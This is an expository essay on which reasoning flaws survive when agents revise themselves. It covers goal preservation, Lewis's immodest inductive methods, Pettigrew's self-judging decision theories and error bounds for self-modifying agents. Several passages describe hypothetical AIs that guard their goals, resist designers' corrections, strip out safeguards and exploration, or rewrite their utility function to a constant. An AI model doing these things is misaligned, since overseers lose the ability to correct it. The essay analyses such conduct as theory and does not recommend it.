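# Which Flawed Reasoning Patterns Persist When Agents Can Revise Themselves

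## What it means for a flaw to survive self-revision

In self-revision, an agent changes its own goals, beliefs, decision rule, code or instructions, or builds a new system to replace itself. For example, a person might resolve to distrust first impressions, or a program might rewrite its own search routine. The agent that exists after the change is called the successor. Philosophers, decision theorists and AI researchers are interested in self-revision because the agent has to judge every proposed change with the reasoning it already has. If that reasoning contains a flaw, meaning a pattern that is bad by some stated standard, the flaw may affect the agent's decision about whether to remove it.

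The theory is much the same whether the agent edits itself or builds something new. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) studies agents that are part of the world they reason about. For such an agent, its future self is just another part of the environment that its present choices affect.

Much of the theory describes an agent by a prior and a utility function. The prior is the set of probabilities the agent assigns before it takes in evidence. Someone who gives rain a 30 per cent chance before looking at the sky has a prior of 0.3 for rain. The utility function assigns each outcome a number according to how much the agent likes it. An option's expected utility is the average of these numbers over its possible outcomes, weighted by probability. If an agent counts one unit per paperclip, a fair coin toss that yields ten paperclips or none has an expected utility of five. Learning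 changes expected utilities but, in the standard theory, not the utilities themselves. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of a shopper who hears that the juice aisle is empty. The shopper has less reason to drive to the shop but likes orange juice as much as before.

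An agent of this kind evaluates self-revision like any other option. It predicts what its successor would do, scores the results with its current utility function, and compares that score with the one it expects if it doesn't change.

### Approving a copy, and approving nothing else

Yudkowsky, in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* (2016), illustrates the comparison with Gandhi, who does not want to kill anyone. Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he foresees that he would commit murders after taking it, and his present values rate that outcome low. A paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that always takes the action it expects to yield the most paperclips, likewise refuses a change of goal, because a successor that cared about something else would make fewer paperclips.

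The paperclip maximiser ordinarily approves only successors that also maximise paperclips, so its goal is reflectively stable. Reflective consistency is a weaker property. A trait is reflectively consistent if its owner would approve a successor that shares it, though the owner might also approve successors without it. The usual example is the satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan whose expected utility clears a threshold. If the threshold is 100 paperclips a day, the agent would accept another satisficer expected to make 105, but it would also accept a maximiser expected to make 400. Its rule doesn't favour the first over the second, so satisficing can disappear in a single revision that the satisficer approves.

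A more recent formal treatment, *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), replaces approval with trust. An earlier stage of an agent trusts a later stage if the earlier one does not prefer to modify the later one, and a set of properties "tiles" if earlier stages trust later ones. The definition is relative to a list of possible modifications, so an agent that tiles against one list might fail against a longer one. The paper's simplest theorem concerns a version of updateless decision theory, in which the agent follows the policy its prior rated best, even where later information makes another act look better. The theorem assumes that a policy's payoff depends only on outward behaviour. For any policy that includes self-modification, there is then another that behaves identically without it and scores the same, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. This is a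 consistency result, since modifying and not modifying can still tie. Demski and colleagues call it unsatisfying because a single calculation fixes the whole policy in advance and no stage has to reason about another stage whose choices it cannot predict.

### Faults that general ability repairs

Yudkowsky calls a trait a reflectively consistent degree of freedom when agents with different versions of it would each approve of their own version. For example, an AI that wants paperclips and an AI that wants people to flourish will each keep its goal as it improves itself, so self-improvement does not determine which goal an AI ends up with.

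Yudkowsky contrasts wanting paperclips with faults such as failing to understand General Relativity or crashing at the sight of a picture of a dolphin. An AI that gets better at understanding the world in general should lose these faults without anyone targeting them, because almost any goal goes better without them. But learning more physics makes an AI that wants paperclips better at producing them and gives it no reason to stop. Knowledge of the world is also not enough to settle concepts that depend on preferences. Yudkowsky's *Humean degree of freedom* gives the example of an instruction to report any important impact of an action. Which impacts count as important depends on what somebody cares about, and facts about the environment alone can't determine that.

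At a 2008 conference, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that agents will generally try to preserve their goals (Omohundro 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*). A change to an agent's software affects its entire future, so improvements are very valuable and even a subtle change of goal is very harmful by the agent's current standards. If a book-loving agent accepted a goal of burning books from a malicious arsonist, it would work against everything it used to care about. The agent can foresee this, so it guards its utility function. Omohundro allowed three exceptions. An agent's utility function might refer to its own stored contents, for instance by rewarding time during which the stored function is zero. Storage might take so many resources that the agent deletes parts of the function it never expects to use. Or the agent might add a desire to retaliate even when doing so harms itself, and show this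 desire to an opponent as a deterrent. He thought the first two were unlikely in practice and the third was more interesting.

The argument depends on how the agent values the future, and a commenter in the online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* wrote the difference out in symbols. Let $s_t$ be the state of the world at time $t$ and $V_t$ the goal the agent has at that time. One kind of agent maximises

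$$E\Big[\sum_t V_{t_0}(s_t)\Big],$$

which scores every later state by the goal it has now, at $t_0$. This agent protects its goal. Another kind maximises

$$E\Big[\sum_t V_t(s_t)\Big],$$

which scores each state by whatever goal it will have by then. If it could, this second agent would immediately give itself a goal that is very easy to satisfy. An agent that fails to foresee how an edit will change its later behaviour has no reason to guard anything either.

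*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) is the main recent challenge to Omohundro. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take suitable means to the ends it has. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and will lose that goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button. She paints on the first day but does not press the button. On the second day she leaves the wall unfinished, but by then she has no goal that requires finishing it. On the paper's account, she never neglects the means to a goal she has at the time. A critic in the discussion of the paper answers that she does so when she decides against the button, because she still wants the wall blue and is choosing an act that will prevent it.

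For an agent that maximises the first sum above, the critic seems to be right, because the unpainted wall is already in the total she is maximising. A narrower challenge survives. *How it could not be instrumental to preserve any goal*, by one of the paper's authors, grants that keeping a goal normally helps to achieve it and is usually rational, and claims only that instrumental rationality does not forbid giving it up. This is a fair objection to the claim that every rational agent, however strange, must keep its goals, but it does little to weaken the prediction for agents built to score the future by their present goals.

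### Staying put and drawing others in

A trait can keep itself in place without spreading to agents that started out differently. Write $V_a(b)$ for the value that an agent of design $a$ expects, by its own lights, from being replaced by design $b$. Design $a$ is self-endorsing if

$$V_a(a) \ge V_a(b)$$

for every available rival $b$. Only the judgements of $a$ appear in that condition. Whether $a$ is also an attractor depends on what other designs would choose: revisions that start from them have to lead towards $a$, perhaps through several intermediate designs, and stop there. A paperclip maximiser and an AI that wants only giant cheesecakes both satisfy the inequality, and neither would ever turn itself into the other.

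Omohundro did claim an attractor, expecting almost all sufficiently powerful systems to end up behaving as expected utility maximisers. He argued that competitors in markets and in nature punish only the irrationalities they exploit, whereas an AI that examines its own structure can look for every weakness and remove those that are easy enough to fix. The satisficer gives his claim some support, since it may turn into a maximiser, and a maximiser would ordinarily expect to lose by turning back.

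But this claim is about the form of the agent and leaves open the contents of its utility function, which are not expected to converge. Stuart Armstrong's *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* (2015) observes that someone revising their morality stops when it no longer recommends any change to itself. Many different moralities would pass this test, which makes no reference to where the person began. *If Anyone Builds It* similarly expects small early differences to produce very different final goals. Its evidence is mostly an analogy to people who trace their adult philosophy to one thought they had at five, six or seven, which makes the point plausible but doesn't show how often this would happen in machines.

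### Whose standard makes it a flaw

A human observer may see a defect both in an AI that keeps making overconfident predictions about biology experiments and in one that tries to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall. *If Anyone Builds It* uses this pair to show that only the overconfidence is a defect from the AI's perspective. Bad predictions interfere with nearly any goal, while the cheesecake goal does very well when judged by how many giant cheesecakes it leads to. A companion page, *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, concludes that an AI will repair itself "according to its current conception of what counts as a 'flaw'".

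Humans are in much the same position with respect to natural selection. It shaped them to spread their genes, yet people who reflect on their lives would rather love a few children than spend all their time donating sperm or eggs.

So the question of which flaws persist has two different answers, depending on whose standard defines a flaw. If the standard is the agent's own, we should expect the agent to repair the flaw. If the flaw persists, perhaps the agent has not noticed it, cannot reach it, or finds that the repair would take too many resources. Omohundro's example is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and who can use up time and energy going round without ever being better off by the traveller's own values. Demski applies a similar test to whole designs in *Seeking Collaborators*, where an architecture is in some sense "no good"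 if an agent built that way would rewrite itself into something that no longer fits the architecture.

If an outside observer's standard determines what counts as a flaw, we should expect flaws in an agent's goals to persist. Revision may even remove things the observer valued. For example, an AI might start with an impulse of curiosity that it doesn't value for its own sake, notice that explicitly calculating the value of information does the same job better, and delete the impulse.

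*If Anyone Builds It* concedes that some people have gone from not caring about slavery to caring about it, which looks like a change in their ultimate values, and that humans do not clearly separate ends from means. An agent that also mixes the two might correct a flaw that a strict expected utility maximiser would keep.

### What can happen to a flaw

Revision can do four things to a flaw.

- It can repair it, as with the overconfident predictions about biology.
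- It can keep it. The cheesecake goal is one case. Another, for Yudkowsky, is a prior that leaves an agent open to Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of enormous stakes dictates the choice.
- It can exchange it for a related flaw. An agent that follows causal decision theory, choosing acts by their effects, would replace that rule where others can predict its choices, but the replacement may still be bad by human standards.
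- It can amplify it, so that each change makes the next one worse or harder to undo.

*If Anyone Builds It* uses drug addiction as its human example of amplification, because some people take a first step through error or preference and are then never willing or able to turn back. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes how this could happen in software. It models the agent as a learner with a set of hypotheses it can represent, a rule for updating them, and a layer that decides which self-edits to accept. An edit to any of these can keep current performance high while making future correction less effective. Feedback that would have fixed a mistake before the edit may then fail to fix it, and the agent's own measure of performance may not show the loss.

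In a fifth case, the agent disowns the flaw but cannot edit it. Someone afraid of flying may know the accident statistics and want to be rid of the fear, yet still feel it at every take-off. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in 2025 that AI systems could not remake themselves at will either, since they understood their own weights (the learned numbers that determine a network's behaviour) no better than people understand their neurons. When a flaw persists for this reason, we cannot infer from its persistence whether the agent approves of it. The obstacle may also be temporary. Omohundro expected that an AI prevented from changing its own code might build a proxy to do the computations it could not.

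### Casper's Achilles heels

In *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, Casper (2020) proposes that a highly capable agent could still have flaws by its own standard. On this hypothesis, even a superintelligent system could stably retain weaknesses in its decision-making that lead it to obviously irrational choices when an adversary sets up the right situation. He calls such a weakness an Achilles heel if designers or training can introduce it, it stays in the system over time, it causes failures in niche situations, and it does little harm in typical ones. The hypothesis would be false if systems at or above human level could rarely or never have such weaknesses.

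One of his nine candidates concerns endless futures. An agent owns a store of utility that doubles at every step but takes a fixed amount of utility to maintain, and it can either tap the store or wait. Suppose the store holds 10 and upkeep takes 1 per step. Tapping now yields 10 and tapping after one step yields a net 19, so the agent waits. The same comparison favours waiting at every later step, so after fifty steps the agent is still waiting, having used 50 on upkeep and received nothing. An agent could do well for a long time without meeting a choice like this.

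Casper then withdraws a good part of the hypothesis for agents that can revise themselves. He writes that an agent with any decision theory that is useful in even a basic sense can recognise the theory's mistakes by applying it to the question of which theory to use. His example is evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that would be the best news. Imagine that smoking is harmless but that a genetic lesion causes both smoking and cancer. An evidential agent abstains because smoking would be a sign of the lesion, and so gives up a harmless pleasure for no protection. Given the chance to rewrite itself before the problem arises, it would switch to a causal rule. A weakness that came from a special training procedure may also disappear because the system does not repeat that procedure when it builds a successor. Casper therefore holds that most Achilles heels are not stable by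 default once a system creates successors, though he exempts some measures that make a system accept correction.

How far this caveat applies depends on how the agent compares its options. In the doubling example, tapping after $n$ steps yields $10 \cdot 2^n - n$. An agent that compares whole courses of action will see that never tapping is the worst, and can build a successor that taps on a fixed date, although no date is best. If the agent instead compares successors only one step ahead, it will always prefer the one that waits a little longer, so each successor it approves will have the same flaw.

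## Why approving of oneself is weak evidence of being right

An agent may approve of successors like itself because its design is good, or because the faults in its design also distort its judgment of them. In *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), David Lewis studied this problem for inductive methods, which he defined as systematic rules for turning evidence into degrees of belief. People can use an inductive method to estimate any quantity, including the method's own accuracy and that of its rivals. Lewis called a method immodest if, by its own estimate, it is at least as accurate as every rival, which makes it self-endorsing with accuracy as the standard.

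Immodesty, or approving of one's own method, is easy to achieve. Lewis borrowed the example of a fortune-teller who is asked whether her crystal-gazing is reliable. She replies that she checked empirically, by asking her crystal ball and seeing the answer "yes" in it.

But you have good reason to distrust a method that lacks immodesty, meaning one that estimates a rival to be more accurate than itself. If you trust the method completely, you also trust that estimate, so you should switch to the rival. If the rival favours a third method, you should switch again, and you will stop only if you reach an immodest one. Lewis concluded that immodesty is necessary for stable trust. It is not sufficient for merit, because choosing among immodest methods still requires other grounds.

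*When Propriety Is Improper* (Blackwell and Drucker, 2017) sets out this argument premise by premise. The argument assumes that people should adopt the beliefs with the best expected accuracy, which someone who prefers to guard against the worst case has no reason to accept. It may also need to assume that people can switch to those beliefs, and someone who can't shake off a fear of flying might be unable to.

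### A theorem that favours recklessness

Lewis then asked how many methods pass the test. He considered a family that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had described, the λ-methods. Suppose an urn holds balls of $k$ colours, and you have drawn $s$ balls, of which $s_i$ have colour $i$. A λ-method assigns the next ball a probability of

$$\frac{s_i+\lambda/k}{s+\lambda}$$

of having colour $i$. This is the share you would get by adding λ imaginary balls, divided equally among the colours, to the real sample. The number λ measures how cautiously the method learns. After one red ball from an urn of red and blue balls, the probability that the next is red is 0.52 if λ is 20, 0.67 if λ is 2, and 1 if λ is 0.

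Lewis measured accuracy as Carnap had, by the average squared error of a method's estimates of how common each colour is in the whole population. He proved that on this measure, for any given sample, exactly one λ-method is immodest. If the sample is empty or all of one colour, that method has λ = 0. Someone who uses it will be certain after drawing one red ball that the next will be red. Even before drawing any balls, they will be certain that any two balls in the urn have the same colour.

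A cautious agent could arrive at this method through a series of switches, approving each of them. For an empty sample, Lewis's general equation reduces to

$$\lambda'=\frac{(N-1)\lambda}{N+\lambda},$$

where $N$ is the size of the population and $\lambda'$ belongs to the method that the current one rates most accurate. With 16 balls in the urn, an agent that starts at λ = 8 will switch to 5, then to about 3.6, then to 2.7, and so on towards zero. In a larger population the steps are smaller (with 1,000 balls the first goes only from 8 to 7.93), but they lead the same way. So λ = 0 is an attractor here, although Lewis thought that adopting it would be a clear case of unreason.

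He kept the requirement of immodesty. If every λ-method were unacceptable, people would have good reasons to reject each of these ways of learning from experience, and he took this as a sign that something else in the set-up was wrong. He suggested considering a wider class of methods or a different measure of accuracy, and preferred the latter.

Spielman (1972), in *Lewis on Immodest Inductive Models*, objected that the equations contained a conceptual error. Once he had corrected it, all admissible λ-methods were immodest, and he concluded that Lewis's criterion was "of no value". Lewis's reply, *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty* (1974), presents the correction as a proposed remedy, under which we estimate a method's accuracy on some evidence without counting its accuracy in circumstances that the evidence rules out. Lewis credits Spielman with a proof that every λ-method is then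 immodest on any evidence. He also repeats that immodesty seems to be a condition of stable trust.

Spielman's result shows that immodesty can't help us choose among λ-methods, but it doesn't show that we could stably trust a method without it. It also makes self-endorsement look even easier to achieve than Lewis had supposed. The method that becomes certain after one ball is immodest, and so is the one with a λ of a million, which barely learns.

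### Why a forecast rates itself best

Something similar happens with a single forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.7 and wonders whether some other number, $q$, would be more accurate. If it rains, the squared error of $q$ is $(1-q)^2$, and if it stays dry, the squared error is $q^2$. By the forecaster's own lights the expected error is

$$0.7(1-q)^2+0.3q^2=0.21+(q-0.7)^2.$$

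This expected error is lowest at $q=0.7$, so the forecaster has no reason to change the forecast. A second forecaster, who gives rain a probability of 0.1, has an expected error of $0.09+(q-0.1)^2$, which is lowest at $q=0.1$, so each forecaster expects the other to do worse.

The second forecaster even expects a smaller error than the first, 0.09 against 0.21. But if rain falls on 70 of the next 100 such days, the second forecaster's average error will be 0.57. Someone who is completely certain expects no error. So the error forecasters expect measures how confident they are, not whether they are right.

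A score is proper if anyone whose probabilities are coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability, expects those probabilities to score at least as well as any alternative. Squared error is proper, but absolute error, which is $1-q$ if it rains and $q$ if it doesn't, is not. The first forecaster's expected absolute error is $0.7(1-q)+0.3q$, or $0.7-0.4q$, which is lowest at $q=1$. Someone who gives rain a 70 per cent chance and wants to minimise absolute error should therefore become certain of rain.

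Blackwell and Drucker dispute an argument by the philosopher James Joyce for ruling out improper scores. Joyce argued that any coherent set of probabilities could be the rational one to hold, because you might learn that it matches the objective chances. He concluded that an acceptable score should never count against it. Blackwell and Drucker reply that someone could be certain that the chance of rain is 1 and yet give rain a probability of zero. These beliefs are coherent, but nothing this person could learn about the chances would make them rational.

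On their account, people who rate their own beliefs below some alternative can change either the beliefs or the way they value accuracy. An agent that can edit its own scoring rule can therefore easily become immodest, meaning that it rates no alternative above its own beliefs, without improving any of its forecasts.

### Using a decision theory to choose a decision theory

In *On choosing how to choose*, Pettigrew (2023) applies a test like Lewis's to decision theories, the rules that sort an agent's options into rational and irrational ones. He begins with a common kind of objection to such rules, using the example of Maximin, which tells you to pick the option whose worst outcome is best. Suppose you must choose between a sure 1 and a bet that yields 3 if it rains tomorrow and 0 if it doesn't, and then between another sure 1 and a bet that yields 3 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains. Maximin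 requires you to take the sure 1 both times, for a total of 2, but taking both bets would give you 3 whatever the weather.

This example, like a money pump (a series of trades certain to leave someone worse off), shows the rule doing badly in one specially chosen sequence. Pettigrew points out that the rule might do well enough elsewhere to compensate. Finding out requires weighing its results in some situations against those in others, which is what a decision theory is for, so he uses each theory to judge itself.

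In the test, an agent chooses among decision theories. Each state of the world specifies which problem the agent will face later, which facts will determine the payoffs, and how the agent will break ties. In Pettigrew's main version, every later problem has two options and two possible states, with utilities between 0 and 1. A theory's score in each state is the utility of the option the agent would pick by following it. A theory passes if choosing it is permissible by its own standard.

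Expected utility theory passes this test. In each later problem, it selects an option with the highest expected utility by the agent's present probabilities, so no rival theory can have a higher average across all the problems. The proof applies to Leonard Savage's version, in which the state of the world does not depend on the agent's choice. Pettigrew leaves open whether causal and evidential decision theory pass.

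Risk-weighted expected utility theory often fails to recommend itself. Lara Buchak developed the theory for agents who give extra weight to bad or good outcomes, as people seem to do in the Allais paradox, where common choices between gambles conflict with expected utility. The agent values an option by starting with its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement multiplied by $R(p)$, where $p$ is the probability of doing at least that well and $R$ represents the agent's attitude to risk. If $R(p)=p^2$, a fair coin toss for 3 or 0 is worth $0.25\times3=0.75$, so the agent prefers a sure 1.

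The same agent may want to follow a different rule before it knows what it will face. Suppose a first coin decides whether it receives 3 or must choose between the sure 1 and the toss. If it plans to take the sure 1, it has equal chances of getting 1 or 3, which it values at $1+0.25\times2=1.5$. If it plans to toss, it has a three-in-four chance of getting 3, which it values at $0.5625\times3$, or about 1.69. So it would rather follow expected utility theory, which recommends the toss.

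Pettigrew calculated how agents with risk functions of the form $R(p)=p^m$ would rate each other, assuming that all problems of his simple kind are equally likely. An agent with $m=2$ preferred values between 1.2 and 2 to its own, so it would become less averse to risk. It did not prefer full neutrality ($m=1$), although a risk-seeking agent with $m=0.5$ did. Under some other assumptions about future problems, the agent with $m=2$ preferred $m=2.1$, which is more risk-averse. An agent that rejects its own attitude to risk will therefore not always move towards expected utility theory. Pettigrew also has no proof that every attitude other than neutrality fails.

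An agent has imprecise credences if a range of probabilities, such as 0.3 to 0.7 for rain, represents its beliefs better than a single number. In 2023 Pettigrew found that nearly all the rules for such agents failed for at least some ranges. The exception was acting on the midpoint of the range, which amounts to expected utility theory with a precise credence. *Choosing How to Choose* (Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek, 2025) concludes instead that the popular rules never straightforwardly undermine themselves, although theories that accommodate risk still sometimes do. But the popular rules often require a strategy that agrees with expected utility theory across all the problems the agent might face, and they often forbid picking at random among the options they leave open.

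For example, suppose an agent with the range above will be offered one of two bets, with equal chances. Each costs 0.4, and one pays 1 if it rains while the other pays 1 if it stays dry. Buying either bet has a positive expected gain at some probabilities in the range and a negative one at others, so a rule that forbids an option only when it is worse at every probability in the range lets the agent refuse whichever bet it is offered. But a plan to buy whichever bet is offered has an expected gain of 0.1 at every probability in the range, while a plan to refuse both gains nothing. The same rule therefore forbids the agent from planning in advance to refuse both bets, even though it allows the agent to refuse either one when offered.

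Maximin passes, despite what happened with the rain bets. An agent might face a problem in which both options yield 0 in the actual state, whichever theory it adopts. The worst case is therefore 0 for every theory, and since maximin compares only worst cases, it permits them all. Maximin is thus reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable. Pettigrew shows that a stricter version, which rules out any option that another at least matches in every state and beats in some, also passes. So do two other rules for agents who can't assign probabilities: maximax, which compares only the best outcomes, and the Hurwicz criterion, which takes a weighted average of each option's best and worst outcomes.

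The rule that every option is permissible also passes the test, though it is useless. Pettigrew therefore uses the test only to eliminate theories. *Rational choice* is similarly lenient. It counts people as irrational only if their own choices can lead them to an outcome they would not have picked from everything available at the start. Anyone irrational in this sense can see the mistake by their own standards. But the definition allows a person to prefer apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples.

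### Can a correct theory forbid its own use?

Pettigrew argues that a correct theory of rational choice could never imply that using it is irrational, so he rejects any theory that does. Suppose a correct theory did imply this. Using it would then be irrational, because a correct theory is right about which options are irrational. But using a theory that is right about what is rational can't be irrational, so the theory was not correct.

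However, a correct theory might be too complicated for anyone to use. Pettigrew answers that he is assuming an agent who always picks an option the theory permits. This defends the premise, but only for ideal agents. An agent with little computing time could have good reason to replace a correct theory with a rough approximation, so the replacement wouldn't show that the theory was wrong.

The premise also fails if using a theory has effects beyond the choices it leads to. For example, a billionaire might pay a fortune to anyone who does not use a certain theory. That theory could still classify every option correctly, including the option of giving it up for the money. Pettigrew's set-up excludes such cases because it scores a theory only by the options the agent picks. An agent can't assume that only its choices matter if others can see how it decides.

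Within the set-up, the premise is harder to reject. If a theory fails, the agent would do better with a rival by the theory's own standard, and a defender has to explain why that standard should apply to medicines and bets but not to theories. A defender of risk-weighting might reply that the situation changes. Before the first coin lands, the chance of receiving 3 without a toss offsets the risk of the toss. Once the agent has to choose, that chance has gone, and caution may again be the right response. If this is correct, a theory could be right about each choice and still not be the best policy to adopt in advance. The reply seems to me a reasonable defence of the theory, but the agent would still rewrite its rule before the first coin landed if it could, so the reply doesn't make its attitude to risk any more durable.

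### Anti-induction and the attempt to break the tie

The oldest version of the problem concerns induction, the practice of expecting the future to resemble the past. David Hume argued that justifying induction by its past success is circular. Lipton, in *Tracking Track Records*, is more sympathetic to this justification. He argues that if we can use induction to evaluate ordinary claims about the world, we ought to be able to use it to evaluate methods too.

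But the opposite method can be supported in the same way. Yudkowsky's essay *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* describes hypothetical minds that think an event becomes less likely the more often it has happened. When asked why they keep using priors that never seem to work, they reply, "Because it's never worked for us before!"

Suppose a mind that expects past patterns to reverse gives another sunrise a probability of $1/(n+2)$ after $n$ sunrises in a row. After eight sunrises it gives the ninth a probability of 0.1, and the sun rises again. If the mind treats its own failures as it treats sunrises, a long run of them gives it reason to expect success next time, and only a run of successes would give it reason to doubt its method. Judging its forecasts by a proper scoring rule won't change its mind either, because a mind with a credence of 0.1 expects that credence to score best.

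*The No Free Lunch Theorem* (Schurz, 2019) pairs inductive prediction methods with counter-inductive ones that always predict the opposite, so each method succeeds exactly where its counterpart fails. One simple inductive method predicts whichever of two events, 0 or 1, has been more common so far, starting with 1 and choosing 1 in a tie. It is always right on the sequence 1111…, while its counterpart is always right on 0101…. A subtler inductive method can look for repeating blocks of two and predict 0101… perfectly, but its counterpart succeeds on repetitions of 1001.

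If all sequences of a given length are equally probable, no method that makes yes-or-no predictions has an advantage. For any such method, each possible pattern of hits and misses corresponds to exactly one sequence of events. So every such method gets all ten predictions right on one of the 1,024 sequences of length ten, and five right on 252. Methods that can give intermediate predictions, such as 0.5, may have fewer extreme results, but their expected success is the same.

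This result depends heavily on the prior. Someone who considers all sequences equally probable thinks that the past carries no information about the next event. Someone who considers all long-run frequencies of 1s equally probable will learn from experience. After seeing $k$ 1s in $n$ events, they will give the next event a probability of $(k+1)/(n+2)$ of being 1. Schurz sees no objective reason to prefer either prior, so he doesn't try to prove that induction is reliable.

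Schurz argues instead that the best we can do is meta-induction, which applies induction to methods. It predicts an average of what the available methods predict, weighted by their success so far. Schurz reports a proof that, in every possible world, a version of this strategy is optimal in the long run among all the methods an agent has access to. The proof does not assume that the future resembles the past. If anti-induction starts to do well, the meta-inductivist can give it more weight. An agent that always favoured the methods with the worst records has no such guarantee. If one forecaster were always right and another always wrong, that agent would follow the wrong one forever. The case for ordinary induction is then that it has been the most successful method so far.

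This does break the symmetry, because the argument for meta-induction does not use meta-induction to evaluate itself. But the guarantee covers only methods the agent has access to, and only the long run. Pitts (2023), in *Does Meta-induction Justify Induction*, accepts that Schurz has largely solved the short-run problem but raises a related one about disagreement over the past. Agents who disagree about what has happened can also disagree about which methods have worked. An agent with a faulty memory of its own predictions could therefore apply meta-induction correctly and still give the most weight to a method that has mostly failed.

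## How small errors carry over from one self-modification to the next

Lewis and Pettigrew tested whether an agent would choose its own method on a single occasion. An agent that can edit itself may face that choice thousands of times, and each edit can change the agent that judges the next one. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models this process formally. At every step, the agent chooses an action in the world and the policy it will follow at the next step. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible history of actions and observations. In a second version, the agent chooses its next utility function, and its behaviour changes accordingly. In both versions, it can also leave itself unchanged.

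Each step yields a utility between 0 and 1. The agent discounts the future by a factor γ, so a unit of utility $n$ steps away counts as $\gamma^n$ now. If γ is 0.9, a unit ten steps away counts as about 0.35, and the discounted total is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 10, even if the agent gets a utility of 1 at every step forever.

### Three ways to value the future

Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent, including a hedonistic agent, which scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. For example, suppose designers reward an agent for winning at chess, but a bug in its text interface lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with a constant 1. A hedonistic agent would approve of this change because it would then count every position as perfect. Everitt and colleagues prove that such an edit is optimal for this agent in every situation.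 This holds even if the agent correctly predicts how it will play afterwards.

An ignorant agent evaluates the future with its current utility function, but it predicts that its current policy will stay in control whatever it does. It therefore assigns the same value to editing itself and leaving itself alone, and it may ruin its code by accident. For example, a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer has in effect changed its own policy, but an ignorant rover would not consider that change when choosing where to drive.

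A realistic agent uses its current utility function and also predicts which policy will be in control. It refuses the chess command because a successor that is content with any position will win fewer games.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every later policy it actually uses will also be optimal by the original utility function. At each step, if the present policy is optimal, appointing a successor that would choose worse after even one possible observation would lower the expected total utility, so the agent appoints a different one. It can still edit itself, for instance to run faster, but only in ways that don't lower that total.

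Self-modification is harmless by the agent's current utility function if the agent foresees the effects and judges them by that function, but the function itself may be wrong. A realistic agent with a bad goal will resist designers who try to correct it. It may also remove safeguards against its own mistakes. If the designers want it to learn its goal gradually, through a utility function that changes with experience, it will prefer a successor that stops learning and keeps the present function. If they make it occasionally try unpromising actions to correct its beliefs about the world, it may remove this exploration because exploring lowers the utility it expects.

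### Errors of knowledge have a constant cost

Everitt and colleagues assumed that the agent always finds the best option. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) keeps the realistic way of valuing the future but lets the agent fall slightly short of perfect rationality. The agent might choose imperfectly, or choose perfectly with a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs or the wrong discount factor. The paper measures the damage at step $t$ by how much less value the agent will get from then on than it still could, without discounting for the steps that have already passed.

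If the utility function is wrong by at most ε at each step, the worst-case loss is

$$\frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

The factor of 2 appears because the agent may overrate the option it picks and underrate the best alternative. Suppose one action is worth 1 and another 0.98, but the agent rates both at 0.99. Each rating is off by only 0.01, but the agent may pick the worse action every time and lose 0.02 per step, for a total discounted loss of 0.2 when γ is 0.9.

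Errors of belief can cost more. If the probability that the agent assigns to any event at the next step is wrong by at most ε, the worst-case loss is

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}-\frac{2}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon)},$$

or about 1.65 when ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.9. This is so much larger because one mistaken forecast feeds into the next. A prediction of events 50 steps ahead can be wrong by almost 40 percentage points. For example, suppose a machine pays 1 per step until it breaks. Careful use never breaks it and careless use has a 2 per cent chance of breaking it at each step, but the agent thinks the chance is 1 per cent either way. It may then be careless forever, at a cost of about 1.5.

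An impatient agent uses a discount factor γ that is smaller than the correct one, γ\*. When γ is close to 1, its worst-case loss is about

$$\frac{2\gamma^{*\,-1/\log_2\gamma}-1}{1-\gamma^*}.$$

The exponent is the number of steps after which a payoff counts for half as much, about 6.6 when γ is 0.9. The paper prints it without its minus sign, which would allow an agent to lose more than the total payoff available. In the worst case, the agent takes every available payoff for six or seven steps and forgoes all later ones. If the correct factor is 0.91, it loses about 0.84 out of a possible 11.1. If the correct factor is 0.99, it loses about 87 out of 100.

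Self-revision preserves these flaws, but none of the resulting losses grows with $t$. An agent that chooses perfectly will appoint only successors that do as well as possible by its slightly wrong standards, so every successor acts as if it had the same knowledge.

### Errors of choice can grow

For an agent that chooses imperfectly, Tětek and colleagues found a worst-case loss at step $t$ of

$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

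Judged at the start, the agent's plan, including its edits to itself, can be at most $\epsilon$ worse than the best plan. With discount factor $\gamma$, a loss of $\delta$ at step $t$ counts as $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ at the start, so the agent might accept a loss of up to $\epsilon/\gamma^{t-1}$ at that step. When $\gamma$ is 0.9, this limit rises by about 11 per cent per step until it reaches the largest possible loss.

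With ε at 0.01 and γ at 0.9, the worst-case losses are as follows.

| Step | Imperfect choice | Wrong utility function | Wrong beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 1.65 |
| 20 | 0.07 | 0.2 | 1.65 |
| 50 | 1.7 | 0.2 | 1.65 |
| 67 | 10 | 0.2 | 1.65 |

Only the loss from imperfect choice grows, overtaking the loss from a wrong utility function at step 30 and the loss from wrong beliefs at step 50. The starting figures are not a fair comparison, because 0.01 limits the total loss from imperfect choice but only the error per step in utilities and probabilities.

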